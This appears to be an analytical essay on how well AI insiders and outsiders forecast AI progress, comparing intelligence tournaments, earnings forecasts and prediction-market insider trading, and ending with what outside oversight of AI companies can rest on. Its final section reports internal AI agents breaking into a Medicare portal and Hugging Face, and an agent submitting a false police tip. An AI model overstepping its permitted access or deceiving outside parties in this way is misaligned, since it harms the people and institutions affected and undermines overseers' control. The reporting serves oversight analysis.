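Redwood Research gave the Anthropic forecast a probability of about 6%. To make the forecast checkable, the post defines "powerful AI" as a system that could do virtually all AI research without human help, do the remote work of a research company in most scientific fields, and take over the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

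It then works backwards from March 2027 to what would have to happen first. By December 2026, AI would have to do virtually all research engineering (writing and running the code that research needs). By September 2026, it would have to complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months. Redwood compared this schedule with METR's time-horizon trend. It read the trend as implying that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take a person only 16 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take 3 hours. Redwood also guessed that models do about half as well on engineering work inside an AI company as on METR's tasks.

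The post considers several reasons why the trend might be too slow a guide:

- AI could speed up AI research well before it can do all of it. Redwood replied that engineers would have to become enormously faster before overall progress changed much, and estimated that a tenfold speed-up of engineers would make progress only about 70% faster.
- A breakthrough could break the trend. Redwood thought breakthroughs of that size in automating software work come about once a decade.
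- Agents had gone from hopeless to decent in only 18 months, so another 18 might be enough to automate engineering. Redwood had some sympathy for this argument, because the trend rests on few years of data from models that could do any such work.

Redwood thought powerful AI would probably not arrive by early 2027, even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026. A model that can do almost everything an engineer does may still lack a few skills that are hard to train, and powerful AI might take another one to four years after engineering is fully automated.

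Events in 2026 have supported parts of both forecasts:

| Measure | Schedule that would fit Anthropic's forecast | Redwood's forecast for December 2026 | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed-up of engineers or researchers | 5 times by September 2026 | 1.75 times | About 12 times, by Anthropic staff's informal estimate |
| Length of engineering task that AI usually completes | Many months by September 2026 | Nearly a working day | About 13 hours (half of METR's 27) |

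On the first measure, AI is ahead of even Anthropic's forecast. On the second, it is slightly ahead of Redwood's forecast and far behind Anthropic's. Staff may be overestimating how much faster they work. They also use unreleased models, and a person who directs many agents at once can get a lot done even if each agent handles only short tasks. The 13-hour figure is also uncertain, because it rests on Redwood's guess that METR's figure should be halved. Naam's comparison of public and internal horizons suggests a far larger gap, at least at 80% success.

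Progress was clearly faster than Redwood expected. METR estimated an 80% horizon of just over three hours in May, nearly eight months before Redwood's trend would have reached it. The post also expected AI companies to reach about $100 billion in annualised revenue by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic passed that figure by July 2026. Redwood's estimate of how faster engineering would affect overall progress has held up better. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, calculates from METR's investigation that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Redwood expected that effect from a tenfold speed-up in engineering, though that speed-up came much sooner than Redwood thought likely.

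One outcome won't be strong evidence of who forecasts better. Redwood assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. On that assumption, Anthropic's Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Redwood's will be about 0.004 if it doesn't and about 0.88 if it does.

### The experts who changed their minds

In November 2026, several outside forecasters said they had been wrong. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported that experts now thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

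Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project gave the fullest explanation, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They wrote that less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast, that of former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, had put the probability of a 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4%. They all now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

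In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected similar changes of mind. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Tadepalli (2026) had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that METR measured how far AI is automating AI research, while the main disagreement is about what happens afterwards. If progress in other fields depends on slowly collecting real-world data, a superhuman AI researcher might not quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything. He also suspects that Anthropic's researchers sped up partly because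 they had more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate.

These changes of mind help Anthropic's forecast less than they seem to. Redwood defines powerful AI as considerably more capable than a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues' methods predict that such a researcher will arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028, with most of the dates in the second half of 2027 or later. If those dates are right, powerful AI will arrive after Anthropic's deadline, though perhaps by only a year or so. Anthropic would then have been closer than Redwood on the pace of progress, even though Redwood was right about the deadline.

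### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might progress until it surpasses humans. The scenario drew on trends, war games, expert feedback and "experience at OpenAI". Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a year earlier, so the team was forecasting from outside, though one member knew how a frontier company had worked in early 2024.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025. They calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, they added that newer data put the figure at about 75%.

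The average hides large differences between predictions:

| Prediction | Scenario | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues), mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

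The last row comes from Todd. Models made only a fifth of the progress on SWE-bench Verified that the scenario predicted, but revenue grew faster than predicted.

The overall grade depends on choices the authors made. Their original graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model should have shown. The 65% figure is roughly an average across categories of prediction. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The authors used the lower figure because they thought equal weighting was a worse measure.

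In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, this would take about 31 months, until around November 2027, and at 65% it would take 35 months, until March 2028. The authors had called 2027 their most likely year, but their medians were around 2028. The grades therefore fit their medians better than they fit the scenario itself.

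The team then changed its forecasts several times. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, had slipped to late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028, mostly because of METR's published time horizons (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August the team reported that its timelines had barely changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). By November the team thought AI was speeding up AI research, the measure it cared about most, by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later, even though progress on benchmarks had been slower than the scenario predicted.

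Kokotajlo consistently expected faster progress than Lifland, who never worked at a frontier company. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s, and the later evidence favoured Kokotajlo. The difference might reflect what Kokotajlo learned at OpenAI, but with only two people to compare, it might just as well reflect temperament.

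### Were leaders only slightly too optimistic?

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had come closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

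A forecast of six months for something that takes 18 is wrong by a factor of three. Outsiders made larger errors in the other direction, expecting progress to take much longer than it did. Todd, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, forecast a FrontierMath score for 2030 that models came close to in about 13 months, at most a quarter of the time he expected. The researchers who expected AI to need about 30 years to solve a famous mathematical problem were wrong by a factor of more than 15. If Todd's rule describes leaders fairly, their forecasts were closer than those of these outsiders.

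The record of company leaders and staff depends on which predictions one counts, so a single tally may not describe them fairly. Of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by August 2026, only one had come true, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Altman's and Amodei's, and one by Elon Musk, who also runs a frontier company, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Musk also said in 2025 that superintelligence would come that year or the next "for sure", which will be right only under a loose definition of the term. But the ledger tracks the most publicized predictions, and extreme predictions probably get more attention. jessicata also found that most of the predictions about 2025 on her list had overestimated progress, and warned that people who expect little change seldom make predictions worth listing.

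One of jessicata's readers suggested writing a program to collect and grade every prediction by about 100 prominent AI commentators, which would remove much of the choice about which predictions to include. Until someone does that for company leaders, their score will depend heavily on who compiles the list.

Leaders and panelists also answered different questions. Panelists predicted public benchmark scores, while leaders talked about jobs, agents and genius. Whether leaders were right about code depends on how loosely their claim is defined and how much code AI writes at the company chosen, so supporters and critics can each pick the definition and company that favor their view. Extending the deadline makes the forecasts even harder to score. In March 2025, Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 was about two years away. Todd's rule would stretch that to between two and six years, or any time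 from early 2027 to early 2031. That range would also fit forecasts by many people who thought Anthropic was badly wrong.

Even the ranking of the other groups isn't stable. By spring 2026, superforecasters on the panel expected slightly longer time horizons than experts did.

Progress sped up during the period Todd examined, so almost anyone who expected fast progress would have looked good. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, who had left Google years earlier, predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year. This was one of the best predictions anyone made, though the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". *AI 2027* also did well by Todd's own measure. At 65% to 75% of the pace it predicted, something due in six months takes eight or nine, well inside the range Todd gives for leaders.

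In other periods, insiders have been far too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) begins in 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, which instead took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. These men built some of the most advanced AI programs of their day and knew more than outsiders about how well the programs worked, but this didn't help them foresee decades of slow progress. A record from 2025 and 2026 can't show whether today's leaders would notice a slowdown any sooner.

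### What distorts insiders' statements

AI companies need enormous sums of money years before their products are expected to repay them. Investors will pay more for a share of a company if they think it will soon be able to sell AI that does the work of many geniuses, so leaders have a reason to name early dates. Leaders may also sincerely believe those dates, because people who expected slow progress were less likely to found an AI company or commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, and so are less likely to be running one.

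Companies also have reasons to understate progress. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Two is also the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy, so the company had an incentive to report a figure just below it. This doesn't prove that the incentive influenced the report, and Anthropic thought its private estimate was probably too high.

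By early November, the company was telling prospective shareholders in a share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which Cotra thinks it had already met. The statement is hedged with both "may" and "imminently", but it probably deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, because a company can be sued if a share filing misleads investors.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* recounts that in September Amodei urged AI companies to slow down because their models were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. This would be an odd request if his only aim were to raise money, although warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also impress investors.

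Secrecy makes it harder to tell a well-informed forecast from a hunch. An employee who has seen an unreleased model's results usually can't cite them, so listeners can only guess from the employee's job and reputation how much evidence supports the forecast. A cautious employee may say nothing, since even a vague forecast could reveal something about the company's plans.

The staff who speak in public may not be typical. Redwood Research knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI as early as the official forecast did, although many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. An outsider who assumed that Anthropic's staff shared the official forecast would have thought they expected powerful AI sooner than they typically did.

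Finally, insiders can influence whether their forecasts come true. OpenAI could assign people and computing power to building its research intern, and could have chosen an easier definition of one if the work had gone badly. A company can get AI to write 90% of its code partly by telling its engineers to use it. Insiders' decisions can also make a good forecast wrong. If Anthropic and its rivals slowed down, as Amodei has advised, powerful AI could arrive later than the company forecast, even if it had understood the technology perfectly.

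### Better information or a faster trend?

Leaders could have beaten outside forecasters because they had seen private results or because they assumed faster progress. The distinction matters to outsiders because they could have assumed faster progress without seeing those results.

In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success. By that standard his prediction came true months early, though not by a standard of 80% success. But he had based it on METR's public chart, and an outsider could have done the same. GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes, and that month ryan_greenblatt published a recent doubling time of 135 days. At that rate the horizon would reach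 eight hours in April 2026, or in late August at the historical doubling time of 210 days.

Over a longer period, the same calculation at 135 days per doubling puts GPT-5's horizon at about 25 hours by 20 November 2026, when METR reported up to 27 hours for public models. The match is partly luck, because METR's tasks had changed by then. At 210 days per doubling, the forecast would have been only 11 hours.

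Outsiders knew about the faster trend but were reluctant to rely on it. ryan_greenblatt expected doubling times of around 170 days for the next two years, slower than the pace he had just measured, which would have given about 15 hours by November. Cotra's median in January 2026 was only slightly above the old trend. Todd says many of his forecasts from early 2025 fell about halfway between the two trends. He had also not realized that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts became more accurate without any inside access.

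The timing of Anthropic's forecast also suggests that private data played a limited part. The company published it in March 2025, but METR dates the doubling of Anthropic's pace to about October 2025, so the company's leaders couldn't have seen measurements of that speedup. Lorica adds that, according to METR, causes other than AI's help probably contributed more to the speedup at first. Anthropic's leaders may have had promising early results from new training methods, but they seem to have based the forecast mainly on a belief that progress would keep speeding up. Private results also don't guarantee a good forecast. OpenAI's staff knew far more about its unreleased models than any outsider, but the company's forecast of "very small discoveries" underestimated what AI would do in mathematics within a year.

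Private data probably mattered much more in the second half of 2026. Lifland and colleagues had the public trend, a detailed model and years of practice, but still gave almost no chance to the speed-up that METR found inside Anthropic, which the company's staff had been able to watch for months. METR's report influenced their new forecast more than any other evidence.

But outsiders had heard about the speed-up before METR's report. Mowshowitz points out that METR's findings matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying, and argues that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. That is easier to say in hindsight, because the same companies had been wrong about code and agents in 2025, and Anthropic's public figure in August was lower than the one in its private report. Many outside forecasters took the speed-up seriously only after evaluators who didn't work for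 the company had seen the data.

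## What private information was worth in intelligence, finance and betting markets

AI leaders gave few probabilities, and outsiders rarely answered the same questions, so it is hard to tell whether private data helped the leaders make predictions. Intelligence agencies and stock markets have longer records of comparable forecasts by people with and without private information, and betting sites now provide a few cases from AI. In these records, private information was sometimes decisive and sometimes made no visible difference, depending mostly on the question.

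### The claim about superforecasters and secret intelligence

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. Five research teams entered, and the Good Judgment Project won. Each year its leaders, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, named the most accurate 2% of their forecasters "superforecasters".

The tournament's most famous result first appeared in November 2013, in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*. Citing an unnamed participant, he wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, still cited a figure of over 30% in the white paper *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021).

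The main evidence for the claim is a comparison by IARPA's programme manager, Seth Goldstein, and colleagues, but they measured something else. They compared the project's forecasts with those of a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network. People in such a market trade shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a share that pays $1 implies a probability of about 60%. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the classified market. They traded in points because money might have created conflicts of interest.

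In a 2022 clarification, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both worked for Good Judgment, wrote that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's average Brier score was 0.15 and the market's was 0.23 (lower is better). But the project pooled forecasts from ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, so the comparison doesn't show how superforecasters alone would have done. Good Judgment has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst.

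Ignatius can't have based his claim on the full comparison, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when he wrote. He may have seen early results or figures from the previous year. Tetlock later described the result as a 25% or 30% advantage over the classified market rather than the average analyst.

### How much of the gap came from the method

technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed the evidence for the research consultancy Arb. The result of Goldstein's comparison depends heavily on how one combines the outsiders' forecasts:

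| Method of combining the outsiders' forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
| --- | --- |
| Simple average | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About equal |
| Best weighted and adjusted average | 34.7% more accurate |

The best method gave more weight to people with good track records, relevant expertise and certain psychological test results. It then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%, which is called extremizing. This helps because forecasters who each hold different pieces of evidence tend to be cautious, and their average stays cautious even when their combined evidence would justify more confidence.

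One way to extremize is to multiply the log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. If such events happen 84% of the time, the expected Brier score improves by about 14%, from 0.152 to 0.131, although the forecasters have no new information. Too large a constant would make the forecasts worse, so the project estimated the constant from earlier questions.

When both groups used a market, the gap almost disappeared. The reviewers still say only that the method explains part of the gap, because nobody has published a test of the best method on the analysts' own forecasts. Goldstein and colleagues also chose that method from about twenty after seeing the results, which could have made it look better than it is, though several others came within 2% of it.

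Some of the remaining doubt concerns the analysts. A commenter on the review pointed out that they chose their own questions, so some may have forecast outside their expertise, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa predicting the price of the rouble. Markets also work badly when too few people trade. And experiments have found that people give secret information more weight than public information, so the analysts may have trusted a weak report because it was classified.

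The two markets performed about equally. Access to classified material may have helped very little on these questions, or the outsiders may have been better forecasters and the access made up the difference. The published results don't show which. A proper test would require giving the same people the same questions with and without the classified material.

Differences in skill were large enough to hide a moderate information advantage. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes figures showing that prediction markets beat teams of ordinary forecasters by about 20%, and that teams of superforecasters beat the markets by another 15% to 30%. All of them worked from public information. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, noted that the project beat the classified market by about as much as the superforecasters beat the project's own market.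 The superforecasters could also judge events 400 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 80 days ahead. On those questions, skill and teamwork were worth about as much as 320 extra days of news, more than four times Buck's 2.5-month estimate of the information lead at AI companies. But an experienced AI forecaster probably has much less room to improve than the tournament's ordinary participants did.

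Other evidence makes intelligence analysts look better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made over about six years. The forecasts were well calibrated and distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, acknowledged that the tournament's best teams had Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts'. But they doubted that the two groups' questions were equally hard, since the analysts had answered over half of theirs almost perfectly. Easier questions can produce better scores, just as a weather forecaster in Phoenix can outscore one in St. Louis because the weather there is more predictable.

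The American agencies made little use of either approach. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times before its funding ended in 2020. Samotin and colleagues say that both the market and the tournament's methods often beat traditional intelligence reports, though reports that use words like "likely" instead of numbers are difficult to score. In one comparison, analysts estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. Good forecasters gave much more accurate estimates, which suggests that the analysts were partly substituting their own opinions.

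### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence officers have long argued about how much of their work could rely on open sources, meaning material anyone can obtain. emptywheel's *Why Has the Intelligence Community Missed So Many Digital Bales of Hay?* quotes a leaked briefing on PRISM, a secret programme that collected data from internet companies. The president's daily intelligence briefing cited PRISM in 1,477 items in 2012, and the programme contributed to nearly one in seven reports by the National Security Agency. These counts don't show how much the secret material added, because an item can cite an intercept that only confirms what was in the newspapers. The same blogger points out that the agencies failed to understand the Arab Spring in 2011, when people were discussing it in public.

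A more useful distinction is between secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody already knows and a spy could steal, while a mystery is something nobody knows yet, such as whether protests will bring down a government. *Notes from Bringing Intelligence About* (2022) includes a passage from a book by intelligence practitioners suggesting that intelligence may now be valuable more for evaluating mysteries than for discovering secrets.

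According to Tetlock, several people involved in the CIA's search for Osama bin Laden were 90% to 95% sure that he was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Outsiders could hardly have estimated the probability, because they didn't know the CIA was watching the compound. Even the CIA's analysts couldn't be certain, since the man inside could have been another terrorist or a paranoid businessman.

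One of the tournament's questions was closer to the boundary between mysteries and secrets. It asked whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Before the tests, the answer was a mystery even to the medical teams, and outsiders could do well by listing the different ways polonium might have got into the body. People who read the question as an accusation against Israel answered too quickly. Once a laboratory had measured the polonium, the answer became a secret, and a technician there would have been better placed to give it than any superforecaster.

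Warren Hatch, Good Judgment's chief executive, acknowledged to Popular Science that public forecasts add little when there isn't much public information, for example when leaders base a political decision on classified data (*How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*).

AI companies face both secrets and mysteries. An unreleased model's test score is a secret once someone has run the test, but the pace of AI progress in 2028 is still a mystery, even to the people who will produce much of it.

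### Company managers and outside analysts

Finance offers a cleaner comparison, because managers and outside analysts often forecast the same number. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared the two groups' forecasts of annual earnings per share, a company's profit divided by its number of shares.

Managers forecast earnings better than analysts when earnings depended on the managers' own actions. For example, if an airline plans to retire old planes and cancel several routes, its managers know how much this will cost, while an analyst may not know about the plan at all. But analysts did better when a company's fortunes closely followed economy-wide factors such as gross domestic product (GDP) and energy costs. If the airline's profit depends mainly on the price of fuel, knowing about the plan won't help much, and an analyst who studies many companies may understand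 the fuel market better than the airline's managers.

Economy-wide shocks don't always favour outsiders, though. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021) reports that managers' forecasts became more accurate relative to analysts' in downturns. The researchers think managers can better infer what a downturn will do to their own earnings. This fits the earlier study if one separates the size of the shock from its effect on the company. Analysts may be better at predicting how far the economy will shrink, but managers know which customers have stopped ordering, which could matter more in a bad enough year.

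Investors also reacted more strongly to managers' forecasts during downturns. They don't seem to have overreacted out of panic, because share prices did not recover in the weeks after managers gave bad news.

Trueman, in *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy of Management and Analyst Earnings*, says earlier studies commonly found that managers' published earnings forecasts were at least as accurate as those analysts made afterwards. This is surprising because an analyst could copy the manager's number and adjust it for any later news. Perhaps analysts are reluctant to abandon their own estimates, or have little to sell if they repeat the company's. Managers can also help their forecasts come true by postponing some spending until the next year, so their accuracy may partly reflect control over the result rather than better foresight.

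An outsider forecasting AI can avoid the first two mistakes. When a company publishes a specific number about its own near future, it is sensible to start from that number and adjust for the company's past errors and its reasons to exaggerate.

### Bets on OpenAI's releases

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, this was the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades. The OpenAI statement quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* doesn't identify any bet, so the dismissal alone doesn't show what the information was worth.

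Unusual Whales, a financial data company, had looked for suspicious bets on OpenAI since March 2023. It flagged 77 positions held by 60 Polymarket accounts, based on factors including the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. Gizmodo says the flagged positions included bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and its video generator, Sora.

The most striking cluster appeared before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 wallets that had never traded staked a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $24,000 each, which is a lot for a first bet.

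In theory, the profit from a bet measures how much the bettor knew that wasn't already reflected in the price. Someone who knows an event will happen and pays 60 cents for shares that pay out $1 makes 67 cents per dollar staked. At 10 cents a share, the profit is nine dollars per dollar staked. At 95 cents, it is about five cents, because the public has nearly worked out the answer. The $309,486 is the amount staked, so it doesn't measure what the bettors' information was worth.

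The bets aren't proof that the bettors had inside information. The 13 wallets could belong to one employee, to several friends of an employee, or to outsiders who spotted a clue on a website. The fact that all 13 won adds little, because they bet on the same outcome and would have won or lost together. The suspicious part is that so many new accounts placed large bets at almost the same time.

Another suspicious bet is weaker evidence of insider trading. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to place a large bet that he would return. The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet was never used to bet again. The bettor could have been someone inside the company, but news outlets were already reporting talks about Altman's return, and a lucky outsider might also have stopped after winning.

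People notice winners much more easily than losers. Suppose 200 people with no inside information open accounts and each make one large bet on a release date, half on each side. A hundred will win, and each will have a new account with a perfect record. To test whether people who open new accounts know more, someone would have to collect all such accounts, including the losers, and compare how often they won with the prices they paid. If those who bought at 60 cents won 90% of the time over many separate events, luck would be a poor explanation.

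A case outside AI comes closer to that standard. Fortune (2026) reports that YouTube star MrBeast's company fired a video editor whom the betting site Kalshi had accused of insider trading. The editor had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos with "near-perfect" success. A long run of correct bets is less likely to be luck than one large win, and Kalshi had identified the editor as an employee who probably had access to unpublished information.

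The AI bets described in these reports are about launches and Altman's job, which a company or its board would settle within days or weeks. This is consistent with insiders knowing most about such decisions, but these are also the bets on which an insider could make money quickly. Someone at OpenAI with good evidence about the state of AI in 2029 might not want to tie up $24,000 for three years, so the lack of suspicious long-term bets is weak evidence about what insiders know.

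Insiders' bets can also reveal their information by moving the price. An outsider who noticed the browser bets could have expected a launch, but with at most 40 hours' notice.

### Does the same pattern hold for AI?

In all three settings, private information was most useful when somebody already knew the answer or a company was about to decide it. Its advantage over outside knowledge was smallest when the answer depended on many people whom no one controlled. AI questions can be sorted in much the same way, though some important ones don't fit.

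AI Digest's respondents did poorly at predicting the risk ratings OpenAI gives its own models. These ratings are much like earnings that depend on managers' own actions, because OpenAI runs the tests, writes the definitions and announces the result.

An employee's advantage shrinks when several companies can settle the question. Suppose four frontier companies each have an independent 20% chance of reaching a benchmark score by the end of the year. An employee at one of them knows whether that company will succeed but has no inside information about the others.

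| Question | Outsider's expected Brier score | Employee's expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will the employee's company reach the score? | 0.16 | 0 |
| Will any of the four reach it? | 0.24 | 0.20 |

On the second question, the outsider should forecast 59%. The employee should forecast 100% if their own company will succeed, and 49% in the more likely case that it won't. The private information removes all of the expected error on the first question but only about a sixth of it on the second.

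This calculation unrealistically assumes that the companies' results are independent. If they all use similar methods and chips, one company's success makes the others' success more likely. At the extreme, if all four succeed or fail together, the employee's information settles both questions. Frontier AI is somewhere between independence and this extreme, so an employee should learn more about the whole field than the table suggests.

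The comparison with GDP fails here because millions of companies and households contribute to GDP, while a few companies produce nearly all frontier models. A laboratory insider is more like an executive at a company that pumps a quarter of the world's oil. That executive has private information about the oil price because the company's own plans affect it.

The events of 2026 support this correction. OpenAI's loss record and Anthropic's measurements of its own research were evidence about the trend itself, and the companies' staff had them months before outsiders did. But like the oil executive, the staff at each company could see only their own company's part of the trend.

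## What outside oversight can rest on

A regulator, a legislature or a company's board has to decide when to tighten the rules on AI development and whom to warn when something goes wrong. Public forecasts are good enough for some of these decisions, but others depend on facts that only company staff have and that better forecasting would not supply.

### What an overseer needs to know

| What the overseer needs to know | Do public forecasts suffice? | What access adds |
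| --- | --- | --- |
| General capability trend | Mostly, for about a year ahead | Early evidence that the trend is changing |
| Scale of computing | Yes for large new sites, roughly for a company's total | How much goes to research and to each training run |
| Timing of releases | To within a few months | The planned date and what might delay it |
| Strongest unreleased model | No, they give only a guess based on the trend | Test results and what staff use the model for |
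| How far AI speeds up a company's research | No | Internal scores, experiment counts and interviews |
| Safety failures | No, they give only a rough idea of how many to expect | Agents' logs and the company's own investigation |

An overseer can tolerate most of the errors outsiders make about trends, computing and release dates. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for several possible futures and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider their plans. One of their examples is AI that completes multiweek software projects by itself. Suppose a regulator takes this to mean a 50% time horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks. Starting from METR's 27 hours in November 2026, public models would reach that horizon in about five and a half months at the most recent doubling time, or eleven months at the older doubling time of seven months. That range is precise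 enough for the regulator to decide when to have its plans ready.

Another of their examples is AI automating more than half of AI research. No public test measures this, and Sarma and colleagues think outsiders' guesses from indirect signals would be "far less reliable" than monitoring by the companies. Events in 2026 suggest they are right. According to Mowshowitz, the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. METR's investigation of Anthropic then pointed to a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Outsiders had some warning, though, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier.

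Public evidence can occasionally settle a question better than a company's own report. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models up to Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the argument relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only this evidence. It agreed because its own tests supported the same conclusion, as did the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. But a lack of public reports is useful evidence only if the public has been using the model, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about a model that a company keeps internal.

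### Two late disclosures

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one without the safeguards that public models usually have, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, though OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

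OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach. It had been reviewing billions of agent runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the incident. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

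OpenAI explained the delay by saying it wanted to finish investigating and then give a detailed account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Australia's acting prime minister had met Sam Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

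A strict disclosure rule could have removed most of the 29 days, but not the 54 days when OpenAI itself didn't know about the breach. An assessor who had read every incident report at OpenAI in July would have found nothing about Medicare. Somebody would have had to search the agents' logs to find the breach sooner.

Anthropic's case involved a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In July, it submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the case publicly in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

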